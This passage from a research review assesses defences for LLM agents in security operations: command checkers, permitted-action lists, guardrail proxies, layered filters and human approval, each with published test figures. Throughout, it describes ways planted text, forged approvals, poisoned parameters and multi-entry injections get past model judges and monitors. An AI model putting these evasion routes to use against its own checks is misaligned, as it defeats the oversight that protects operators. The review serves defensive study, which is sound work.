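| 22 text patterns | 38 | 0 | 0.01 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 66 | 6 | 460 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 87 | 4 | 50 ms |
| Model judge on every command | 148 | 37 | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 181 | 151 | 17 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 167 | 6 | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with judge | 167 | 3 | 2.32 ms |

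CARE's recall was 75.9% and its false-positive rate 0.91%, compared with 67.3% and 11.25% for the model judge alone. It still missed 53 dangerous commands, nearly a quarter of the total. The guards from OpenAI, Meta and IBM are general content checkers that weren't built for shell commands, so their results are weak evidence of how well a specialised model would do.

The rules issued 117 warnings, turned 94 of them into denials and sent the other 23 commands to the judge. The judge denied 20 and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. Those three account for the entire difference between the last two rows, which is small enough that it could easily be chance. Consulting the judge made the slowest 1% of checks take 50 milliseconds or more, a minor delay for an agent that takes seconds to choose each step.

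CARE rarely interfered with ordinary work. An agent completed 57.3% of 300 everyday tasks without a guard and 57.0% with CARE, which denied one command. Granite Guardian denied 131 commands and reduced completion to 36.7%.

Dangerous commands are much rarer in real use than in the main test. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. At its measured false-positive rate, the model judge would wrongly block about 1,100. This difference is probably the best practical reason to apply the rules first.

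To see what each score contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time from the rules-only version. It caught 93 dangerous commands without the meaning score, 116 without paths, 134 without patterns and 161 without structure. It caught 17 fewer when they removed the 92 ATT&CK rules, and 15 fewer when they removed the 16 handwritten rules. Either the handwritten rules are unusually good or they fit this kind of test data unusually well.

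### Programs the rules don't know

CARE's settings may explain why it missed so many commands. Its list covers about 250 programs, and any program not on the list gets a base value of 0.35 for meaning. That adds 0.105 to the total, which is below the warning threshold, so an unfamiliar program runs without a warning unless something else about the command looks suspicious.

When Liu and colleagues lowered the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, the rules caught 213 of the 220 dangerous commands but blocked 76 of the 329 harmless ones. So 46 of the 53 dangerous commands missed at the higher threshold had scored between 0.10 and 0.15. Doubling the weight on meaning, which also pushes unknown programs over the threshold, produced the same rates. Liu and colleagues don't break down the misses by program, but these results strongly suggest that the missed commands used unfamiliar programs.

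This makes CARE closer to a list of known dangers than to an allow-list. Blocking every unfamiliar program would be intolerable for a general coding agent. A SOC agent that only searches logs and collects evidence needs far fewer programs, so its operators could add those to the list and use the lower threshold. They would have to measure the false alarms on their own commands, since the rate of 76 in 329 comes from a mixture of everyday tasks.

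### Commands from other collections

CARE did worse on dangerous commands from sources its rules covered less well. The researchers paired each new collection of dangerous commands with an equal number of harmless ones. The following counts are calculated from their published scores.

| Collection | Dangerous caught, CARE | Dangerous caught, model judge | Harmless blocked, CARE | Harmless blocked, model judge |
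|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins, programs absent from the rules (69) | 41 | 61 | 9 | 16 |
| Exploit-DB, published attack code (123) | 66 | 88 | 10 | 27 |

The judge caught many more dangerous commands on both, but also raised more false alarms. On the Exploit-DB commands, even the list of 22 text patterns caught 86 and blocked only two harmless commands. CARE did much better on disguised commands, detecting about 90% of 250, although the judge detected 98%.

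CARE's false-positive rate also rose, from 0.91% to between 8% and 13%, partly because the test was harder. About a third of the pool of harmless commands, such as a deletion command used to clear temporary files, had been selected because they contained alarming words. But a SOC's commands also contain such words, so the false-positive rate there might be closer to 8–13% than to 0.91%.

In another test, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to requests for harmful actions, and the researchers used a sandbox to run the commands that each guard allowed. With no guard, 449 ran successfully. The rules alone reduced that to 224, but adding the judge raised it to 315. The judge allowed 92 commands that the rules would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully.

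Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been lenient because the same model had written the commands. They didn't try a different judge, so this remains a guess. A judge that can only overturn blocks can reduce false alarms but can't improve recall, and in this test it lowered recall substantially. An operator who cares more about preventing harm than avoiding interruptions could leave the judge out and treat every warning as a denial.

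### Injection against the judge

The judge's prompt contains the original command word for word, comment included, along with the score, the checks that fired, the matching rules and an instruction to answer "dangerous" if unsure. CARE treats an unreadable reply as a denial. These precautions are sensible, but the paper reports no test in which a command contained text aimed at the judge. The disguised commands tested only whether CARE could recognise a hidden action. CARE's smaller exposure to injection is therefore an inference from its design.

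The main test gives a rough worst case. If planted text had fooled the judge every time, at most the 20 commands it denied would have run, leaving CARE with 147 of the 220 dangerous commands caught. The model judge alone caught 148 when nobody was trying to fool it. However, the 23 commands that reached the judge came from a fixed collection. An attacker could study CARE's public rules and look for harmful commands that score in the range where the judge decides.

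Giving the judge the parsed command without its comments, which the shell ignores, would leave less room for a message, though file names and other arguments could still hold one. The picnic command would score at most 0.105, so CARE would allow it without asking a model.

CARE also judges each command in isolation. An attacker can spread a harmful task over several steps that each look routine, and Liu and colleagues say CARE isn't designed to detect this. It doesn't receive the user's request either, so it can't distinguish a file transfer that the user asked for from one that resulted from planted text.

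### Sending doubtful commands to a person

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model out of the decision on individual commands. ClawGuard compares each tool call with lists of allowed and forbidden programs, files and network addresses. If anything in the call is forbidden, ClawGuard blocks the call, even if another rule allows it. If a call matches neither list, ClawGuard asks the user and blocks the call if the user doesn't answer in time.

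A model does help write the lists. Before the agent uses any tool, ClawGuard asks the model which files, addresses and commands the user's task requires, and the user confirms the answer. The model hasn't read any outside text at that point, so an attacker has had no chance to influence the list through the model. Fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored login keys, override whatever the model and the user agree on.

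ClawGuard's normaliser treats disguise as a warning sign in itself. It looks for encoded characters, unusual quotation marks and similar tricks, rates how heavily disguised the command is, and sends anything rated medium or high to the user. This could catch a disguise that CARE's canonicaliser can't undo. But administrators' own scripts use some of the same features, so a SOC might have to review many legitimate commands.

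The normaliser also rewrites text more crudely than a parser does, removing quotation marks before it compares a command with the rules. The command `touch "the picnic has moved.txt"` creates one file, but without the quotation marks it would create four: `the`, `picnic`, `has` and `moved.txt`. The shell still receives the original command, so it runs correctly, but a rule about file names would check the wrong names.

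Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On three benchmarks with attacks in web pages and local files, the models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks without ClawGuard and between 99% and 100% with it. ClawGuard helped more when the planted text was in the agent's own tools or in skills, which are instruction files that extend what an agent can do. It raised average resistance to attacks in skills from 56.7% to 86.7%.

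The security tests automatically refused every call that needed approval. With the same automatic refusals, agents kept 87.4% of their normal success on harmless tasks. This rose to 95.1% when a user could approve up to three calls per task, but the security results don't apply to that setting, because a user who can approve calls can also approve an attack.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among an agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own systems and may have been less careful than usual, but Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of requests. An analyst watching for intruders would presumably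 be more suspicious, though a queue full of routine requests would tire anyone.

ClawGuard's failures also show a limit of any command checker. Six attacks through skills succeeded with GPT-5.4, and the same six worked on most of the other models. They changed the standards the agent used to judge or edit something, for instance by telling it to ignore certain failures in an evaluation, and none of them needed a suspicious command. A planted note that makes a triage model write "benign" works the same way, so a command checker would have nothing to stop.

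### A shell that asks a model by default

The prototype Linux shell aegish relies much less on fixed rules. It decodes disguised text and blocks a short list of known dangers, then sends every other command to a model, which allows it, asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. If a command runs a script, aegish adds the script's contents to the prompt. When one command contains another, aegish checks the inner one, runs it in a sandbox and shows the model the result. The model therefore gets more information about what the command will do than CARE's judge does, but also more text that an attacker might have written.

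Aegish's developers tested nine models on 676 harmful commands from GTFOBins and 496 harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash blocked 97.8% of the harmful commands, and four of the nine models blocked more than 95%. All nine accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless commands. These results are much better than those of CARE's judge, so Liu and colleagues' comparison probably understates what a good model can do with careful instructions. But the aegish test was easier in some ways, because its harmless commands were mostly simple, a request for confirmation counted as acceptance, and the model's instructions included examples of the same kinds of misuse.

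Calling a model for every command is also slow and fairly expensive. The developers estimate that most of the models take 10 to 15 seconds per command, and that checking a thousand commands costs between 59 cents and $12.89. Some commands were missed because the model gave no answer. Safety filters blocked the response to 21 harmful commands sent to Claude Opus 4.6, much as they did with Cohen's malware sample.

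To discourage injection, aegish escapes the command and labels it as data. The developers acknowledge that injection may still work, and their benchmark has no commands designed to fool the model.

### Allow-lists as people write them

A command allow-list refuses or questions every command not on it. Its strength depends on how well the program reads shell syntax and how broadly people write the entries. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that parsing errors in Claude Code before version 1.0.93 let commands that were not read-only pass its read-only check.

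Broad allow rules are a more common weakness. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets users allow every command that starts with certain exact words. A rule for `git status` permits little more than checking the state of a project, but a rule for `python` permits any Python program. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own Codex users had allowed everything beginning with `python`. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing any use of an interpreter such as Python.

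Both companies now use a model for some decisions that users once made. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox and consults a reviewing model only when the agent requests an action the sandbox forbids. The sandbox limits the damage from unreviewed commands, so the allow-list matters less.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different order of checks. Before calling a model, auto mode uses fixed rules to allow read-only actions and edits within the current project. It also applies users' deny rules and their allow rules, except allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gives a quick yes or no on everything else, including most shell commands, and reconsiders at greater length only the actions it would block.

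Like CARE's judge, the second look reduces false positives but misses more of the actions it should catch. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

Anthropic protects the classifier from injection by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes everything else the agent has read, and the agent's explanations, so that neither can bias the classifier towards approving an action. This blocks a route for injection that the prompt in *AgentTrust* leaves open. The classifier must still see the command, so any text the agent has copied into it from an attacker will reach the classifier too.

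In independent tests in July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks and the classifier had few left to stop. In a separate test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those actions contained text addressed to the classifier.

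Anthropic's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and a programmer's messages usually provide some evidence of this. If a SOC copied this design, an agent triggered by an alert would have no such messages, only its operator's standing instructions. Those would need to state in advance which machines and accounts the agent may touch, because the alert itself may contain instructions from the attacker.

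## Permitted-action lists and layered defences

Commands are hard to check because an agent can write almost anything. In a stricter design, the model only picks an action from a short list and names a target, and ordinary software writes the command. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) describe a SOC system that works this way and also puts filters around the model. They published tests of both parts in October.

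### From a choice to a command

Suppose an alert reports that a computer at 198.51.100.7 is guessing passwords on a login server. The model reads the alert and returns an action, "block IP", and a target, the address. A central program called the manager fills in a prewritten command for the machine's operating system, provided that three checks pass:

- The action is on the list. This system allows six: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script built from the manager's own templates.
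- The target fits its type. For "block IP", it must match a strict pattern for network addresses.
- The finished command uses a permitted program and contains no special shell characters or known destructive patterns.

The manager also caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action against the same target, so a burst of alerts can't set off hundreds of commands.

Planted text might make the model return an address with a second command attached. The manager would reject this because the result no longer has the form of an address. CARE's rules have to catch dangerous commands among any that an agent might write, whereas this manager only fills in templates its developers wrote.

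The model still chooses the action and the target, and Koutidis and colleagues accept that an attacker may influence both. The addresses of the company's own mail server and of the gateway that Nguyen's system blocked have the same form as an attacker's address, so both would pass the type check. A short list also does not make a model choose well. The agents that Barnes tested had only three containment actions, and every model used at least one of them wrongly in 45% or more of incidents.

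Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built 13 tasks with 12 tools, such as sending email, changing a configuration and adjusting industrial equipment. They counted how many of 33 harmful tool calls each kind of check would allow.

| Check | Harmful calls allowed (of 33) |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| List and simple checks on arguments | 18 |
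| List and stricter checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the current task, with a rule against sending out confidential data | 1 |

The permitted-action list alone stopped only six. The simple and strict argument checks performed equally well until the simulated attacker varied the form of the arguments, so a SOC that tests its validator with a few obviously bad values could easily mistake a weak validator for a strong one.

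Aljumaily and colleagues also ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind the strictest check. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the check let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were fixed and the models old, but the result shows that a check outside the model can block most attacks even when the model is fooled by most of them. The attacks that get past the check mostly use a permitted action with false content, such as saving a false report in the proper place. Stricter checks can't stop these attacks or the ones that got past ClawGuard.

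### The live test

Koutidis and colleagues staged three attacks against a working copy of their system: password guessing, a reverse shell (a program that gives an outsider control of a machine) and misuse of a valid account. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions.

For the password guessing, it proposed blocking an address 36 times, with the right target each time, even though one alert contained planted text. For the reverse shell, it correctly proposed killing a process, but took the target from the alert's metadata instead of using the process number in the log. For the misused account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

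The system ran none of the 41 commands, but Koutidis and colleagues had set it to manual-only mode, in which every action waits for a person's approval. They conclude that the action list and the type check contained the model's errors, but the commands would have stayed unsent even without those safeguards. They also predict, reasonably, that the manager would have rejected the reverse-shell target for having the wrong form. If the model had instead chosen the number of another running process, the type check would have passed it.

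The four address blocks would also have passed. They would have helped somewhat, but an intruder with a working password can log in again from another address. Koutidis and colleagues regard this error as bounded because every action on the list is safe, but the list includes deleting files and disabling users, which are safe only with the right target. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate misdirection, since the researchers report only one alert with planted text and no attempt by an attacker to get a harmless server blocked.

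### Checking where a target came from

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) calls the remaining attack "parameter poisoning", in which the agent makes a legitimate tool call but the attacker has chosen one of its values. The paper proposes tracing each value to its source and checking whether that source has the authority to decide it. In one example, a customer review mentions a location that fits the user's task. The review supports choosing that location but has no authority to decide it, so the software blocks the call.

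*ROPE* (2026) uses fixed code for a similar check. A program outside the agent labels each tool result with its origin. When the agent tries to change something, the code checks the origin of every sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. Read-only calls always pass, so the agent can still investigate.

A SOC could require the target of "block IP" to match the source address that the server recorded for the connection. This check, which is close to Nguyen's defence, would reject an address taken from a user name or an error message, even if it was well formed. The check wouldn't be enough if an intruder attacked through a business partner's hijacked machine, because the recorded address would be the partner's. A list of addresses that the system must never block would cover the most damaging cases.

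These checks can also catch accidental errors. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong value can come from trusted material without any injection, as when an agent puts a genuine value in the wrong argument. The reverse-shell error in the live test looks like a case of this. The paper proposes authorising each value against the user's intent. This is awkward for an agent triggered by an alert, because its operators would have to write that intent in advance, as a response rule for each type of alert.

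### Patterns for building agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It describes six ways of building agents that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
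|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into a listed action and never reads the result | Affect the choice, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its steps before reading outside data | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | Make the answer for its own item wrong |
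| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while another reads it and has no tools | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the outside data | Change the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it | Affect any step before the removal |

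Koutidis and colleagues' action list resembles an action selector but lacks its main protection. An action selector chooses an action based on a user's request, whereas the SOC's model chooses after reading the attacker's log entry.

The principle, like the rule of thumb that David C repeats, is too strict for a SOC to follow literally. Even a SOC's ordinary rules block addresses in response to what attackers do, such as failing to log in fifty times. It would be more practical to restrict which evidence can trigger an action, allowing a count of failed logins or a recorded source address but not a sentence in a user name.

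Map-reduce suits triage fairly well. If a separate model labels each log entry, planted text in one entry can't change the labels of the others. But then no model sees the whole sequence of events, and a stolen password often becomes obvious only when somebody compares several logins. Ordinary code would have to compare them using the labels and the typed fields.

The patterns can also make agents much less useful for ordinary tasks. CaMeL, a system that follows the code-then-execute pattern, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures that Aljumaily and colleagues cite. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which CaMeL completed only 30% of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 80% for the undefended agent, and used 4.86 times as many tokens. The difference between the two results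 suggests that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

### Filters around the SOC's model

The other half of Koutidis and colleagues' system is a proxy, a program that sits between the SOC's software and the main model. They built it with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. Before the main model receives an alert, the proxy calls a model to check whether the text contains an attacker's instructions or only describes an attack. After the main model responds, the proxy makes another call to check whether the response reveals private data. All these calls went to Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

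The researchers tested the proxy on 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless log lines. They also tried two checks in front of it that needed less compute. One was a pre-filter that used text patterns and Unicode normalisation. The other was Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model that passed only suspicious text to the proxy.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | False positives | Model calls per request | Median time |
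|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 s |
| Pre-filter, then proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model, then proxy if suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

Phi-4 was the detector both alone and inside the proxy, so most of the improvement from 25% to 94.5% probably came from the proxy's more specific question. The proxy takes 14 seconds per request, so the researchers' single Apple computer could screen about 6,100 requests a day, one at a time. They consider this delay acceptable for responses that a person will review anyway, but too long for a check that has to finish before a user can log in.

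The small model was fast because it cleared most text itself, but it wrongly cleared many of the attacks. Sending everything it cleared to the proxy as well brought recall back to 95%, but that took 3.64 calls per request, more than using the proxy alone.

The main weakness of this test is its choice of attacks. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 of the 200 from three public jailbreak benchmarks and placed them in web requests, system logs and login messages. Most jailbreak benchmark prompts are written to get harmful content from a model. They look out of place in a log, and an intruder who wants an alert closed doesn't need such content. The proxy's 94.5% result is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles forged approvals, which were the most effective way to change GPT-4o-mini's labels.

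The other 50 attacks were altered versions of the same prompts. The researchers used look-alike letters in 20, Base64 in 15, fake system labels in 10 and zero-width characters in five. They then built the pre-filter to reverse these four changes, and it caught all 50. It apparently caught none of the other 150, since stopping exactly 50 of the 1,200 requests would account for the fall from 3 calls to 2.88. It added only one attack to the combined recall, a prompt with look-alike letters that the proxy had missed. The pre-filter is still worth adding because it adds almost no overhead, but the test can't show how well it would catch disguises its developers hadn't chosen.

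The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one error in 1,000 lines is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.6%. The lines came from ordinary Linux, Windows, Apache and login-server logs, so they don't test the harder case of a harmless alert that quotes an injection.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, tested 20 injections planted in security alerts. Pattern rules in the SIEM caught three, and NeMo Guardrails, running on the open model Gemma 3 12B, caught 18. The system has a list of four permitted answers: block an address, delete a file, kill a process or do nothing. But it uses the language model to check whether an answer is on the list. A line of ordinary code could do this check exactly, and planted text couldn't alter how it works.

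### LogInject and its missing baseline

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written for log analysis. Its benchmark, LogInject, which appeared in July, has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks are meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Against three production models, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

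Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks. They report that these layers reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% succeeding. The abstract doesn't give the starting rate, but these figures imply that it was about 87.5%. Rounding could explain the difference from the 88.2% peak, but not from the 83.4% average, since a fall from 83.4% to 8.4% would be a reduction of 89.9%. The 90.4% reduction therefore seems to describe the most vulnerable case, not the average one.

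The difference is small, and three layers that stop about nine in ten attacks are worth having. But 8.4% of attacks, or about one in twelve, still succeed, so an attacker who makes twelve independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers also spread planted content over several log entries, and these attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. This weakens any filter that reads entries one at a time, because each entry may look harmless alone while the model reads them together. Both SOC systems described above have this gap, since the proxy treats each request separately and Gazani and colleagues' prototype judges each alert separately. A filter can close the gap only by reading the same group of entries as the model.

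### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks should get past both. Independent here means that an attack which gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same text:

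P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a checker should block. One layer was AgentTrust's set of 174 text rules, and the others were language-model judges.

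| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

By the formula, the misses of the two judges, both Claude models, had a correlation of about 0.43. The misses of an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge overlapped about as much, so choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the overlap. Some actions are probably hard for any language model to judge, though Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains.

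These results favour pairing a model with fixed rules over pairing it with another model. The rules must also be good enough to add something, and they missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-related actions that they weren't written for. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% by a stricter count. The new rules stopped nothing that any group of three judges had let through, because the judges were already catching the same actions. A vendor's figure for a filter tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the filter will add to a particular pipeline.

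Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. On another team's collection of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the layers, although an intruder who had studied the rules could.

Koutidis and colleagues' proxy missed 11 of the 200 attacks and their pre-filter missed 150. If those failures were independent, about eight attacks would have got past both. Ten did, but the difference could easily be chance. Even eight would be only a small improvement on the proxy's 11, because the pre-filter missed three-quarters of the attacks.

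*SAGE* (2026) adds that a shared cause of failure limits how much extra layers can help. If there is a 2% chance of something that defeats every layer at once, no number of extra layers can guarantee a joint miss rate below 2%. A forged approval is a likely example in a SOC. It contains no suspicious characters for a normaliser to remove, no typical attack wording for a pattern filter to match and no obvious instruction for a judge to flag, so text filters of different designs could all pass it. Looking up the approval in the company's own records would catch it, because that check doesn't depend on the wording.

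### Layers that interfere with each other

Multiplication also assumes that each layer works as well in the pipeline as it did alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven jailbreak defences on older open models. The stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate layers' results. It also let through more attacks than expected wherever the data were good enough to compare.

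Chen and colleagues found out how such failures arise by combining 13 defences into 65 stacks for an office agent. The two-layer stack below puts markers around outside text and limits the agent's tools. The four-layer stack marks outside text, cleans it with two programs and checks each tool call.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
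|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | |
| Two layers | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Four layers | 5.0% | 0% | 8% |

The four-layer stack stopped every fixed attack largely because the agent could hardly do anything. Against attacks tailored to each stack, it did no better than the two-layer stack, and both figures were 8%. The tailored attacks differed between the stacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't justify losing nearly all useful work.

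Of the 38 harmless tasks that the four-layer stack failed, 30 failed because of how the defences interacted. In a separate check of two of those defences, one added marker characters to a file's number, so the file tool could no longer find the file. A SOC could have the same problem if a layer altered a process number or network address before it reached the manager. Preserving the record of where cleaned text came from raised the stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, while the success rate of fixed attacks stayed at 0%. Layers therefore need testing together, on ordinary work as well as attacks.

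### The price of approval and short lists

Many systems send doubtful cases to a person, which can make a filter look better than it is. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those 47 count as caught, but 9.8% if they count as not stopped, which is only slightly better than the next judge. The right figure depends on whether a person is available and refuses the action.

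Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Aljumaily and colleagues built this into a simulation, in which the chance h that a reviewer catches a bad request is

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of harmless requests per task, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With L at zero, a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests when k is 0 and 56% when k is 10. The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them in people, so the simulation can show how repeated requests weaken a safeguard but can't predict the miss rate in a real SOC.

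Even a reviewer who never tires can't be the only safeguard. If the reviewer's miss rate stays at 10%, an attacker who can make the agent request approval 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. In the simulation, a hijacked agent with no other check got a severe action approved in every run, and in 92.6% of runs when neither fatigue nor repetition affected the reviewer. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest an approval budget, under which software refuses every request after a fixed number. With a budget of three, the attacker's chance would fall from 88% to 27%. But an intruder could use up a SOC's budget with false alarms, and the software would then refuse a request the SOC needed to approve.

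Which actions go to the reviewer also matters. In the simulation, asking for approval of only the most severe actions added nothing, because the strictest automatic check had already blocked the bad ones. Review helped when it also covered minor permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text. Average harm then fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, and the agent made 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would generate 570 requests. The real number would probably be higher, since a SOC agent reads untrusted text in almost every task.

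A short action list limits how a system can respond. Koutidis and colleagues say theirs favours containment because it has no entries for installing a patch or restoring an earlier configuration. Supporting those actions would require a longer list or a person's approval. Their system took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposal, but a proposal made overnight may wait much longer for an analyst to approve it.

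The delay of waiting for an analyst's approval is easier to justify for some actions than for others. A SOC could let software block an outside address for ten minutes without asking, if the address came from the connection record and was not on the protected list. A mistaken block would then last only ten minutes. Deleting a file or disabling an administrator's account can do lasting damage if the target is wrong, so an analyst's time is better spent reviewing those actions.
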